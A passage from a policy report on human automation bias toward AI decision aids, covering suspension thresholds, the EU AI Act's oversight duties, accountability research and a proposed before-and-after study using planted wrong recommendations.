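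The unit should set the threshold before it starts using the aid, because people who depend on a system can easily dismiss three errors as bad luck. The unit also needs someone with the authority to withdraw the aid, and enough trained staff to work without it. A duty to suspend a risky system, such as the duty in Article 26, is hard to obey if the organisation has already dismissed the people who used to do the job.

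### Evidence that rules change reliance

There is no direct evidence yet that any of these rules makes people rely on AI more appropriately. The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet. The revised bank guidance draws on 15 years of supervisory experience, but it includes no figures on how often bank staff accepted wrong output or whether the earlier guidance made a difference. The military texts do not require states to measure reliance or publish the results.

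The most relevant evidence comes from experiments on accountability. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports holding people responsible for results more than it supports rules that mainly hold organisations accountable for paperwork, such as training certificates and logs.

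The EU's two starting dates could let researchers test its rules. They could plant wrong recommendations in stand-alone systems before and after December 2027 and count how many the staff accept. People who use systems embedded in products could serve as a comparison group until August 2028, when their employers' duties begin. Some employers will comply early, which would make any effect look smaller, so researchers would need to start measuring well before December 2027.
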